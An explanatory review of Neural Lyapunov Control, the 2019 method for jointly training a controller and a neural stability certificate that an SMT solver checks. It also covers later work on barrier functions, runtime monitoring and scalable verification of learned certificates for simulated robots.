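# Ya-Chien Chang's Neural Lyapunov Control: its influence on learned certificates and its limits

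## What does Neural Lyapunov Control do, and what did the 2019 paper show?

Neural Lyapunov Control is a method for designing a controller for a machine, such as a robot or an aircraft, together with a mathematical proof that the controller keeps the machine stable. A controller is a rule that turns the machine's current state (its positions, angles and speeds) into commands for its motors. Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao of the University of California, San Diego, introduced the method in *Neural Lyapunov Control* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. By then researchers could train neural networks to control machines well, usually by trial and error, but a network that succeeds in a thousand test runs may still fail from a new starting position. Chang and colleagues count safety among the obstacles to using such controllers in practice, citing *Concrete Problems in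 AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Their method trains a second function alongside the controller, and a solver checks whether that function has certain properties at every state in a region. If it does, the controller keeps the machine stable there.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

Russ Tedrake's course notes *Underactuated Robotics* (2024) introduce the idea with a pendulum that has friction. In practice nobody can write down a formula for its angle over time, but its total energy is easy to write down. That energy changes at the rate $-b\dot\theta^2$, where $\dot\theta$ is the angular velocity and $b$ is the strength of the friction, so it never rises. With a little extra argument about the instants when the pendulum turns round, this proves that the pendulum comes to rest, whatever path it takes.

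A Lyapunov function plays the part of the energy in systems where the physical energy is of no help. Write the system as $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the command. Once a controller $u(x)$ fixes the command, the motion depends on the state alone: $\dot x = f_u(x)$. An equilibrium is a state at which $f_u$ is zero, so that the system stays put; by convention it sits at the origin. The equilibrium is stable if the system remains as near to it as one likes, provided it starts near enough, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it. To prove asymptotic stability it suffices to find a smooth function $V$ that meets three conditions on some domain $D$ around the origin:

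$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ for } x\neq 0,\qquad \nabla_{f_u}V(x)=\sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}\,[f_u]_i(x)<0 \ \text{ for } x\neq 0.$$

The sum in the third condition is the Lie derivative, the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. Computing it requires only the gradient of $V$ and the equations of motion, not their solutions, so a claim about trajectories over infinite time can be checked as an inequality at each state.

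A trajectory that starts near the edge of $D$ can leave it while $V$ is still falling, and the conditions have not been checked outside $D$, so they do not guarantee that every trajectory starting in $D$ converges. A sublevel set, all states with $V(x)\le\beta$, is a region of attraction if it lies wholly inside $D$, because a trajectory could leave it only if $V$ rose above $\beta$, and $V$ falls everywhere in $D$ except at the equilibrium. Tedrake gives the example of $\dot x=-x+x^3$ with $V=\tfrac12x^2$. The Lie derivative is $-x^2+x^4$, which is negative for $-1<x<1$ except at $x=0$. The region of attraction therefore includes the whole interval, and it cannot be larger, because $1$ and $-1$ are also equilibria.

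### The older ways of finding one

Finding a Lyapunov function is a separate problem from checking one. The standard shortcut is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which replaces the equations of motion with their linear approximation at the equilibrium and computes the linear controller that best trades off deviation against control effort. The same computation also gives a quadratic Lyapunov function. Far from the equilibrium, the approximation is no longer accurate, so the proof of stability no longer holds.

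A more ambitious approach, sum-of-squares programming, searches among polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere, so the method requires $V$ and minus its Lie derivative to have this form. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) explains that, for a fixed degree, finding the coefficients is then a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices. These matrices grow quickly with the number of variables. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) gives their side length as $\binom{n+d}{d}$ for a polynomial of degree $2d$ in $n$ variables. A polynomial of degree six therefore needs a matrix with 84 rows for a system with six state variables and 455 rows for one with twelve.

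The *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix*, a supplement to the 2019 paper, raises two further objections to polynomial methods. First, robots' equations contain sines and cosines, which these methods must replace with Taylor approximations, so the resulting proof applies to a slightly different system. Second, some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. The known example is $\dot x=-x+xy,\ \dot y=-y$, where $x$ can first grow by a factor exponential in the starting value of $y$, which no polynomial can offset. This second objection matters less in practice than matrix size or non-polynomial dynamics, because it concerns stability from every starting point in the plane, and Neural Lyapunov Control certifies only bounded regions.

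### The learner

Chang and colleagues replace the polynomial by a small neural network with two layers of tanh units, tanh being a smooth S-shaped function. Smoothness matters because the Lie derivative needs a gradient everywhere. "Small" is meant literally: the networks in the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* have four or six hidden units, and the one for the inverted pendulum has 25 parameters in all. The controller starts out as the LQR solution. Training then adjusts controller and Lyapunov function together by gradient descent, so as to reduce a quantity that the paper calls the empirical Lyapunov risk:

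$$L_N(\theta,u)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max\big(0,-V_\theta(x_i)\big)+\max\big(0,\nabla_{f_u}V_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big)+V_\theta(0)^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are sampled states. Each term penalises a violation of one of the three conditions: a negative value of $V$, a positive Lie derivative, or a nonzero value of $V$ at the origin. The samples need no labels giving the correct value of $V$, so the falsifier can later add states to the training set without further work.

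An optional term, the average of $\|x_i\|_2-\alpha V_\theta(x_i)$ with a tunable $\alpha$, regulates how quickly $V$ rises with distance from the origin. It is meant to fit a larger sublevel set into the domain, and Chang and colleagues report that it can change the learned controller substantially.

A risk of zero proves very little, because it is computed at only $N$ states out of a continuum, and the Lie derivative may well be positive between them. Even a network that outputs zero everywhere, which is useless as a certificate, has zero risk.

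### The falsifier

The second half of the method therefore looks for states that break the conditions. It hands a solver this formula, for $x$ in the domain $D$:

$$\Phi_\varepsilon(x)=\Big(\sum_i x_i^2\ge\varepsilon\Big)\wedge\Big(V(x)\le 0\ \vee\ \nabla_{f_u}V(x)\ge 0\Big).$$

A solution is a point $x$ outside a ball of small radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$ around the equilibrium where $V$ is either not positive or not decreasing. Any such point is a counterexample. If none exists, the second and third conditions hold everywhere in the domain outside the ball, but the check establishes nothing about points inside it.

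The solver is dReal, an SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula (here one over real numbers) can be satisfied. No program can do this exactly for all formulas containing sines. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore relaxed the requirement slightly. Given a small number $\delta$, a delta-complete solver must return either "unsat", meaning that the formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", meaning that a slightly loosened version of it has one. For instance, the loosened version of $x=0$ is $|x|\le\delta$. This relaxation makes the problem decidable on bounded domains, though it is still NP-complete for formulas built from addition, multiplication, exponentials and sines.

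The solver searches over boxes. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the equation is $x-y^2=0$, with $x$ between 1 and 2 and $y$ between 0 and 4. For $y$ between 2 and 4, interval arithmetic puts the left-hand side between $-15$ and $-2$. That range excludes zero, so the solver can discard that half of the box in one step. When it cannot discard a box, it splits the box and tries again. It stops when no boxes remain or when it reaches a box too small to be worth splitting, in which case it returns δ-sat.

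An "unsat" verdict is a proof because a sound solver never discards a box that contains a true solution. When every box is gone, the solver has covered every state in the region, including the ones between the samples. A δ-sat verdict may be a false alarm, which the method tolerates because it only adds one more state to the training data. Chang and colleagues keep $\delta$ well below $\varepsilon$ to make false alarms rare. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces logical proofs that an interactive theorem prover can check.

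The learner first trains on randomly sampled states until the risk settles. The falsifier then searches for counterexamples. Any it finds are added to the training set, and the learner trains again. The loop ends when the solver returns "unsat". Nothing guarantees that it will end, but if it does, the controller comes with a proof.

### What the learned controllers look like

*Neural Lyapunov Control* uses a neural network for the Lyapunov function, but every controller in the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* is linear, a weighted sum of the state variables. The pendulum's is $u=-23.17\,\theta-6.80\,\dot\theta$. For a two-link robot, training changed the gains on the first joint from LQR's $-49.5$, $-17.0$, $-17.0$ and $-10.1$ to $-39.5$, $-20.1$, $-21.5$ and $-10.1$, and the appendix credits the changes in the gains with tripling the region of attraction. (It later gives the first learned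 gain as $-49.5$, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.) The appendix defends its use of linear controllers by citing work by Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht, who found simple linear policies competitive in reinforcement learning. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes the 2019 result as linear controllers with neural Lyapunov functions, for "simple nonlinear systems".

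### The experiments

Chang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems. The inverted pendulum has to balance upright. The wheeled vehicle has to follow a circular path, and its state is an angle error and a distance error. The Caltech ducted fan models a landing aircraft in hover, steered by two forces. The two-link robot is a double pendulum with a motor for each link. The team ran the falsifier with $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $\delta=0.01$, then repeated the check with the smaller $\varepsilon$ shown here. The paper gives no unit for the times.

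| System | State variables | Verified domain | Learning time | Falsification time | Iterations | $\varepsilon$ in final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | $\lVert x\rVert_2\le 6$ | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 | 0.04 |
| Path following | 2 | $\lVert x\rVert_2\le 0.8$ | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 | 0.01 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | not stated | 1455.16 | 50.84 | 3000 | 0.01 |
| Two-link balancing | 4 | $\lVert x\rVert_2\le 0.5$ | 6000 | 458.27 | 4000 | 0.01 |

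In all four cases, the learner took far longer than the solver. The solver's time depended on more than the number of state variables, since it took nine times as long on the two-link robot, which has four, as on the fan, which has six. For the fan and the linked robots, the authors relaxed the conditions slightly after learning had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

Versions of *Neural Lyapunov Control* differ on which robot the last row describes. The conference abstract mentions "humanoid robot balancing", and the conference text gives the same times for a humanoid modeled as a three-link pendulum, but a later version gives them for the two-link robot. The three-link robot appears in a video on the project page, and the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* prints a Lyapunov function for it, valid within radius 0.5. No separate running times exist for the three-link robot.

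Neural Lyapunov Control's main reported result is regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR. It gives a comparison with sum-of-squares only for the inverted pendulum, because in the other examples the sum-of-squares function failed the solver's check. For the pendulum, sum-of-squares gave an ellipse 1.75 long and 1.2 wide, and LQR one 6 long and 0.1 wide, while the neural Lyapunov function passed the check out to radius 6. That radius describes the domain, and the region of attraction is the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. The paper reported this region as three times the size of the LQR one. That figure presumably refers to a larger LQR region that ignores the error of the linear approximation, since three times the thin ellipse would still cover less area than the sum-of-squares ellipse.

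Chang and colleagues also claim that the sum-of-squares region for the pendulum is invalid, because they plot trajectories that start inside it and escape. Yet they report that the same sum-of-squares function passed the complete check. Both can be true only if the check covered a smaller set than the plotted region, or if the plotted trajectories belong to a different controller, and they do not explain which. In either case, the larger verified domain is still a valid result, but the suggestion that sum-of-squares gave a false certificate does not hold.

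### How new it was

Each part of the method had a precedent, as the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* describes. Spencer Richards and colleagues had trained neural Lyapunov functions in 2018, but for controllers given in advance, and they checked the conditions by sampling. James Kapinski and colleagues had paired counterexamples with dReal in 2014, for low-degree polynomials and systems without a control input. Hadi Ravanbakhsh and Sriram Sankaranarayanan had used a learner and a verifier to synthesise controllers, also limited to polynomials. The 2019 paper's contribution was to combine these parts, training a neural certificate and a controller together on non-polynomial dynamics, with a solver that covers the region between the samples.

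One of the three NeurIPS reviewers looked at the same precedents and found the paper's originality hard to assess. Another asked how often training fails and whether the method could handle unknown or non-smooth dynamics, such as those of a walking robot. The third called the paper "a very strong contribution" but asked for a test on a physical machine, and was underwhelmed when the authors replied that they could add one with wheeled robots. The published experiments are all simulations. The meta-review accepted the work as novel and of interest to the field, but asked for better presentation, better experiments and a fuller discussion of how general the method is.

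## How did later researchers take the method up, and how did it extend from stability to safety?

Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) credit Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) with the first joint optimisation of a controller and a Lyapunov certificate in their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2023. Sicun Gao co-wrote both papers, so the credit is not independent, but the history in the survey supports it. Researchers had proposed neural Lyapunov functions as early as 1994, and by 2008 had trained them for systems with two or three state variables. In 2018, Richards and colleagues started from a small region around the equilibrium and enlarged it step by step, but only for a fixed controller. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), who were not involved in either paper, cite the 2019 paper in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done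 Dynamically* as one of the sources of the "learner-verifier framework", their name for the loop of learner and falsifier.

Some later researchers kept the solver but changed the property to be proved. Andrea Peruffo, Daniele Ahmed and Alessandro Abate, for example, used an SMT solver and counterexamples to train certificates of safety. Others dropped the complete check, because the computation it requires rises steeply with the size of the network, and trained much larger certificates on samples alone.

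### A general recipe

Both groups train in much the same way. Write each condition that a certificate must meet as $c_i(x,V)\le 0$. The survey by Dawson and colleagues then gives one loss for every kind of certificate:

$$\mathcal L_V=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\big(c_i(x_j,V),\,0\big).$$

The $x_j$ are again sampled states, and the weights $\alpha_i$ set how much each condition counts. With the three Lyapunov conditions, this loss is essentially the empirical Lyapunov risk from 2019, and a loss of zero still does not prove that the conditions hold everywhere.

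Neural Lyapunov Control (2019) trains the controller only to satisfy the certificate. A controller can also be trained to imitate an expert controller that is too slow to run on the robot, or to maximize a reward while the certificate's loss constrains it. Often no controller needs to be trained, because a suitable certificate determines which commands are acceptable in each state.

The method also extends to contraction metrics, which are certificates for following a moving reference rather than settling at a point. A contraction metric assigns to each state a matrix $M(x)$ that measures the distance between neighbouring trajectories. If that distance shrinks exponentially everywhere, the controller can track any trajectory the system can physically follow, and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. The survey's example uses 100 reference trajectories of ten seconds each to train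 a metric for a ground vehicle with three state variables, together with a controller that imitates a more computationally demanding one. The vehicle then follows a trajectory that was not in the training data.

### Why a stable system can be unsafe

We can use its energy to prove that the pendulum with friction is stable. But if released on the left, the pendulum swings past the lowest point and partway up the right side before it settles, and it hits anything fragile standing there. Its energy never rises along the way, so the stability proof does not rule out the collision.

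Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) define the difference between stability and safety precisely in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*. Stability requires the system to be at the equilibrium from some time $T$ on, where $T$ may be infinite, but places no condition on forbidden states before $T$. Safety requires the system to stay outside the forbidden set at all times. A system can be safe without being stable, such as a satellite that circles another forever at a permitted distance and never converges. For systems that must be both, Edwards and colleagues define a property called "stable while avoid" and prove it with two certificates, one for stability and one for safety. Their software trains controllers and certificates together and checks them with an SMT solver, which keeps the 2019 loop of training and checking but changes the conditions in the formula.

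A Lyapunov function can sometimes certify both stability and safety. If one of its sublevel sets contains every starting state and no forbidden one, the system can never leave that set and is therefore safe. But a function trained only for stability may not have such a sublevel set, particularly when an obstacle lies between the start and the goal.

### Barrier functions and how they correct a command

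A barrier function $h$ drops the requirement of convergence. In the survey's convention, $h$ is at most zero on a set that contains all the starting states and positive at all the forbidden ones. (Many papers reverse the sign.) Along every trajectory it must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\le-\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, usually just $\gamma h$ for a positive constant $\gamma$. Inside the permitted set $h$ is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and $h$ may rise. The nearer the state comes to the boundary, the more slowly $h$ may rise, and at the boundary it may not rise at all. With $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ the inequality gives $h(t)\le h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a value that starts negative stays negative. A Lyapunov function has to fall all the time, whereas a barrier function leaves the system free to move about inside the set.

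This definition presupposes a controller. A control barrier function requires only that an acceptable command exists in every state. For systems of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, in which the command $u$ enters linearly, the condition is

$$\inf_{u}\big[L_f h(x)+L_g h(x)\,u+\alpha(h(x))\big]\le 0,$$

where $L_fh=\nabla h\cdot f$ and $L_gh=\nabla h\cdot g$ are the Lie derivatives of $h$ along the two parts of the dynamics. The expression in brackets is linear in $u$, which makes it cheap to enforce while the robot runs. Suppose some other controller, perhaps a neural network without any guarantee, proposes the command $u_{\text{ref}}$. A quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, then finds the nearest acceptable command:

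$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{ref}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_fh(x)+L_gh(x)\,u\le-\gamma h(x).$$

Suppose a cart moves at whatever speed $u$ the controller commands, and a wall stands 10 metres along the track. Let $x$ be the cart's position in metres, $h=x-10$ and $\gamma=1$ per second, so that the constraint is $u\le 10-x$. If the controller commands 3 metres per second when the cart is at 4 metres, the program leaves the command unchanged. At 9 metres, the program cuts the same command to 1 metre per second, and the cart never reaches the wall.

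Real machines are harder because their commands set forces rather than speeds. The barrier must then account for braking distance and, for a drone, its tilt, since a drone has to tilt before it can brake sideways. Such functions are difficult to write by hand, so researchers became interested in learning them. In their survey, Dawson and colleagues train a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on 100,000 sampled states for a satellite that must stay within a certain range of distances from another. The loss penalises outputs with the wrong sign at permitted and forbidden states, and states where the quadratic program has no solution.

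The same program can include a Lyapunov condition as a second constraint. The usual design always enforces the safety constraint but relaxes the stability condition when the two conflict. The robot can then get stuck in front of an obstacle if every safe command leads away from the goal.

### One certificate for both properties

Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, a paper that Gao also co-wrote, avoid this conflict by training a single function. It must be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, at most $c$ at safe states and above $c$ at unsafe ones. In every state other than the goal, some command must also achieve

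$$L_fV(x)+L_gV(x)\,u+\lambda V(x)\le 0$$

for a positive constant $\lambda$. Then $V$ shrinks at least exponentially, which brings the system to the goal, and it can never climb from below $c$ to above it, which keeps the system out of the unsafe states.

"Robust" here means tolerant of errors in the model. For instance, the simulated quadrotor's mass may lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5. Training imposes the condition only at the extreme values of the uncertain parameters. This is enough because the dynamics are linear in those parameters, up to a constant, so a command that satisfies the condition at the extremes also satisfies it for every value in between.

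The network for $V$ outputs the squared length of its last hidden layer, so $V$ cannot be negative. A second network generates commands during training, mainly to show that acceptable ones exist. At run time, a quadratic program finds the acceptable command closest to that of a standard controller such as LQR. The method was compared with robust model predictive control (MPC), which replans a few steps ahead at every moment while allowing for disturbances.

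| Simulated task | State variables | Success, learned / MPC | Average error, learned / MPC | Milliseconds per command, learned / MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite rendezvous | 4 | 100% / 39% | 0.14 / 6.38 | 8.2 / 187.3 |
| Segway under an obstacle | 4 | 100% / 21% | 0.04 / 1.40 | 4.4 / 214.8 |
| Planar quadrotor among obstacles | 6 | 83% / 53% | not given | 18.6 / 276.9 |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 9 | 100% / 100% | 0.46 / 0.10 | 9.7 / 316.2 |

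Success means that the system stayed safe, except for the planar quadrotor, where it means reaching the goal without a collision. The MPC figures are for a new command every 100 milliseconds, but the planner was too slow for that, so the simulation had to wait for it. The learned controller's speed advantage is convincing, because the learned function already sums up the long-term consequences of a command and the program has to look only one step ahead. The success rates are harder to interpret. This version of MPC handles only linear models, a disadvantage in tasks with strongly nonlinear dynamics, but in the tasks with obstacles it received a safe path to follow, which the learned controller did not.

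The 83% figure is the most informative, because a valid certificate, strictly obeyed, rules out both collisions and failures to arrive. The certificate must have been invalid or not strictly obeyed, and the design allows both. At run time, the quadratic program may relax its constraint, at a high penalty, whenever it would otherwise have no solution. Training imposed the conditions at random samples, no solver checked the resulting function, and plots showed scattered regions where the conditions fail. Dawson and colleagues argue that small, sparse violations cause only temporary overshoots. But their plots are two-dimensional slices of spaces with four or more dimensions, and they concede that good results in simulation do not replace rigorous verification.

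### Proving that a neural barrier is valid

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, provide such a verification without an SMT solver. Their method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each piece, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the equations of motion, then combines them into a bound on the whole barrier condition. If this bound doesn't show whether the condition holds, the method splits the piece along its longest edge and tries again. It can also prove that a condition fails, so it could replace the falsifier in a training loop.

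On two test systems, bound propagation verified certificates with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. dReal, the solver used in the 2019 paper, took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the same networks. On a third system, bound propagation took 25 seconds and dReal timed out. dReal also timed out on the largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, which bound propagation verified in 145 seconds. These networks are far larger than those of 2019, which had four or six hidden units, but the systems are not much larger, with two to four state variables. The slowest case took 36 minutes and about three million pieces.

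Verification can also be part of training. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, pass whole sets of states through the network instead of single samples, and penalise the worst value the output could take on each set. The boundary where the barrier equals zero shifts with every training step, so the method encloses it again each time and bounds the Lie derivative there. A loss of zero then proves that the barrier is valid, so no separate falsifier is needed.

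Much larger systems can be certified if they have a special structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certify a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in 787 seconds, showing that every phase that starts below $\pi/16$ stays below $\pi/8$. The method needs a monotone system, one in which raising any state variable never lowers a later one. Every state above a forbidden state must also be forbidden, as with excessive traffic density. The barrier can then be monotone as well, so checking two corners covers a whole box of states. If the barrier is acceptable at the lowest corner, the method requires it to be acceptable one step after the highest corner. Every state in the box lies between these corners, so the same holds for all of them. The number of simulator runs can therefore grow in proportion to the number of variables instead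 of exponentially. The method does not apply to a car steering between two obstacles, because moving further to the right is sometimes safer and sometimes not.

Such a proof covers one fixed set of forbidden states, so a new proof is needed whenever an obstacle moves. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) train one barrier in coordinates relative to a single obstacle and apply it to each obstacle on a map. They prove this valid if those coordinates carry enough information to predict their own change. Leaving out the direction of the obstacle can break this condition. A small aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting thrust and letting gravity slow it, while one approaching from above can use its engine. A barrier that ignores direction cannot distinguish the two cases. The barrier for a quadrotor with twelve state variables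 worked on new maps without retraining, but Bhave and Khound checked it on samples, so the result for the trained network is a statistical estimate. Their theorem also assumes that a single command can satisfy the constraints of all the obstacles at once.

### Certificates without a proof

Unproved certificates are therefore common, and Dawson and colleagues defend them in their survey on two grounds. First, they help in training, because the penalties steer the controller towards stable or safe behaviour even if the final function is not valid everywhere. Second, they can be used in operation with a runtime monitor, a program that tracks how fast the certificate's value changes as the robot moves. If the required inequality fails, the certificate no longer guarantees anything, and the monitor switches the robot to a fail-safe mode.

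The first argument is sound but does not address safety. The second is too strong, because such a monitor raises an alarm only once the inequality fails, and by then a safe way out may no longer exist. The monitor also checks only the rate of change, so if the network wrongly gives a forbidden state a negative value, the robot can enter that state without any alarm.

Henzinger and colleagues address the first of these problems with a monitor that looks ahead. At each step, it computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, given the known limits on the system's commands. If that region touches a forbidden state, the monitor verifies the barrier along the nearby part of its boundary. They tested it on a satellite rendezvous with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. A complete check of one barrier network, with eight layers of 16 units,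 had not finished after two hours. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 200 steps ahead. In 323 simulated runs with this network, it found violations in 5 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead and in 164 when it looked 200 steps ahead.

The monitor's results also depend heavily on the lookahead. The absence of an alarm applies only to the next few seconds of the current run. A short lookahead misses most of what a longer one finds, but a long one raises more false alarms because the computed region includes states that the system will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues add that a fail-safe may still react too late if the system is already near the edge of the certified region. Their monitor also predicts with the same kind of model as an offline proof, so an error in the model can make both wrong.

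## How large a system can be trained and verified?

In the tests by Henzinger and colleagues, a complete check of one barrier network had not finished after two hours. Stability certificates run into the same limit. The solver has to show that the highest value of the Lie derivative in the region is below zero. For a neural network, the Lie derivative is nonconvex and has many local maxima. Finding one of them doesn't bound the others, so a proof has to cover the whole region. This problem is NP-hard even for networks of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$, and every known algorithm may take exponentially long in the worst case.

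The cost grows fastest with the number of state variables. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, calculate how many boxes a search may have to examine. Suppose the domain is a cube of side 1 in $n$ dimensions, the required accuracy is $\delta$, and the search knows only that the function's slope never exceeds $K$. The worst case is then on the order of

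$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt n\,K}{\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

boxes. With $K=1$ and $\delta=0.001$, that makes two million boxes for two state variables, 16 trillion for four and about $4\times10^{27}$ for eight. If the search also knows a limit $H$ on the function's curvature, the number falls to $(nH/\delta)^{n/2}$. With $H=1$, this gives 2,000 boxes, 16 million and $4\times10^{15}$. Actual searches need far fewer, because they discard large parts of the domain early.

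Verification also takes more computation as the network grows. A ReLU unit is either on or off, so $N$ units that can switch within the region allow up to $2^N$ combinations. In their 2022 survey, Dawson and colleagues reported that one mixed-integer method could handle 16 neurons and SMT solvers up to 30. They knew of no effective method for more than about 100 neurons.

### Making the training reliable

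A solver can only confirm a certificate that training has produced, and the 2019 method often produced none. Grande, Peruffo and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control*, trace this to several faults. The controller had to start from an LQR solution, which takes expertise to compute. dReal tended to return similar counterexamples in succession, so much of the training data came from a small part of the state space and the networks overfitted to it. Training also sometimes stalled until someone restarted it with new random weights.

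Grande and colleagues run a fast numerical test before the dReal solver to get more varied counterexamples. The test evaluates the Lyapunov conditions on a grid of states and adds a random selection of the violations to the training data. dReal runs only if the grid shows no violation. Once the data set reaches a fixed size, the method deletes the oldest counterexamples but keeps the original samples, which cover the whole domain. To keep training from stalling, the method gives the controller and the Lyapunov function separate learning rates that rise and fall in cycles. A short period of large steps can restart progress without discarding what the network has learned.

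They then ran both methods on the inverted pendulum, 50 times in each of six settings. A run succeeded if it produced a verified controller within the allowed number of iterations.

| Method | Iterations allowed | Success with LQR start | Success without LQR start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method, one restart | 2 × 1,000 | 78% | 0% |
| 2019 method, no restart | 1,000 | 52% | 0% |
| Augmented method | 1,000 | 84% | 60% |

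The zeros suggest that the 2019 learner was mostly refining a controller that already worked. It is harder to tell which remedy helped, because Grande and colleagues did not test them one at a time. They also used a simpler Lyapunov function than the 2019 tanh networks. It squares linear combinations of the state variables, so $V$ is an ordinary quadratic function. The tests also left out the term that enlarges the region of attraction.

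The augmented method also stabilised the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection, in seven of ten runs with a nonlinear controller. The controller acts directly on each of the three variables, which makes the task easier than it sounds. Neither test goes beyond three state variables. Wei and colleagues report that the 2019 method did not converge in a reasonable time on their systems with four or more state variables, although the 2019 paper reports success with four and six.

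### From SMT solvers to bound propagation

In 2021, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, by Hongkai Dai and colleagues, replaced the SMT solver with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Dai and colleagues worked in discrete time, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, where the Lyapunov function has to fall at each step: $V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)<0$. This condition contains no gradient, so $V$ can be a network of ReLU units, and another such network can model the dynamics. The change in $V$ is then piecewise linear, and the mixed-integer program can find its maximum exactly. Each ReLU unit that can switch within the region needs one 0-or-1 variable.

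Junlin Wu and colleagues extended the approach in 2023 to systems described by equations rather than by a network. They divide the domain into cells and enclose the equations in each cell between two linear functions. During training, they find counterexamples by gradient search, which takes much less computation than calling the solver. But larger networks still need more 0-or-1 variables, and the time to solve the program can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

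Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on a network's output instead of an exact maximum. The simplest version uses only intervals. For example, it can bound $\max(0,x)-x$ for a single ReLU unit whose input $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. The unit's output lies between $0$ and $1$, and $-x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so their sum lies between $-1$ and $2$. The true range is $0$ to $1$. The computed range is wider because the method ignores that both terms depend on the same $x$.

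Linear bounds preserve that connection. Between $-1$ and $1$, $\max(0,x)$ lies between the lines $x$ and $(x+1)/2$. Subtracting $x$ from both lines gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of $(1-x)/2$, which is at most 1, so the result is exactly the true range. Any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound for $\max(0,x)$, and the verification program α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes to tighten the result. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the region and tries again on each part, which is called branch and bound. In the example, splitting at zero would bring even the interval method's upper limit down to 1. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle many parts at once, whereas dReal runs only on ordinary processors.

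Lujie Yang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN in 2024 to verify neural controllers in discrete time. They added a separate condition that no trajectory leaves the training domain, which allows the certified region to extend to the domain's edge. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues used bound propagation during training. Their method penalises the guaranteed bound over whole boxes of states and splits the boxes where the bound is too loose, so the networks it produces are easier to verify.

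### Finding larger regions

All these methods train within a box that the user must choose, and most start from a controller that already works. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, argue that both practices keep the certified regions small. The region of attraction cannot grow beyond the training box, but a large box is hard to sample. For a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the box, so random samples almost always miss it. Counterexamples can repair a controller that nearly works but cannot produce one from scratch.

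The first stage of their method relies on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. Follow the system from a starting state $x$, and add up its distance from the equilibrium over all future time. For a suitable measure of distance, the total is finite if the trajectory converges and infinite if it does not. A tanh function then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$W(x)=\tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty \|\phi(t,x)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

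where $\phi(t,x)$ is the state at time $t$, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. $W$ is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. A network trained to approximate $W$ therefore also estimates where that region ends.

Simulating every trajectory until it converges would take too long. Li and colleagues simulate only a short time $T$, which can be as little as 0.01 seconds, and let the network estimate the rest. If $x_T$ is the state reached at time $T$, and $I_T$ is the part of the integral up to then, the network's value at $x$ should be

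$$W(x)=\tanh\big(a\,I_T+\operatorname{artanh}W(x_T)\big),$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

The training data combine states inside the current estimate with states where $W$ is close to 1. The method periodically simulates trajectories that start inside the estimate and enlarges the box to contain every state on the trajectories that converge. The second stage uses gradients to search for counterexamples, then trains to eliminate them.

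Both stages are necessary. On the cartpole and on a planar quadrotor, the first stage alone produced controllers that passed the test on simulated trajectories, but the certificates still had counterexamples. The second stage alone and the full method with random sampling both failed even the test on simulated trajectories.

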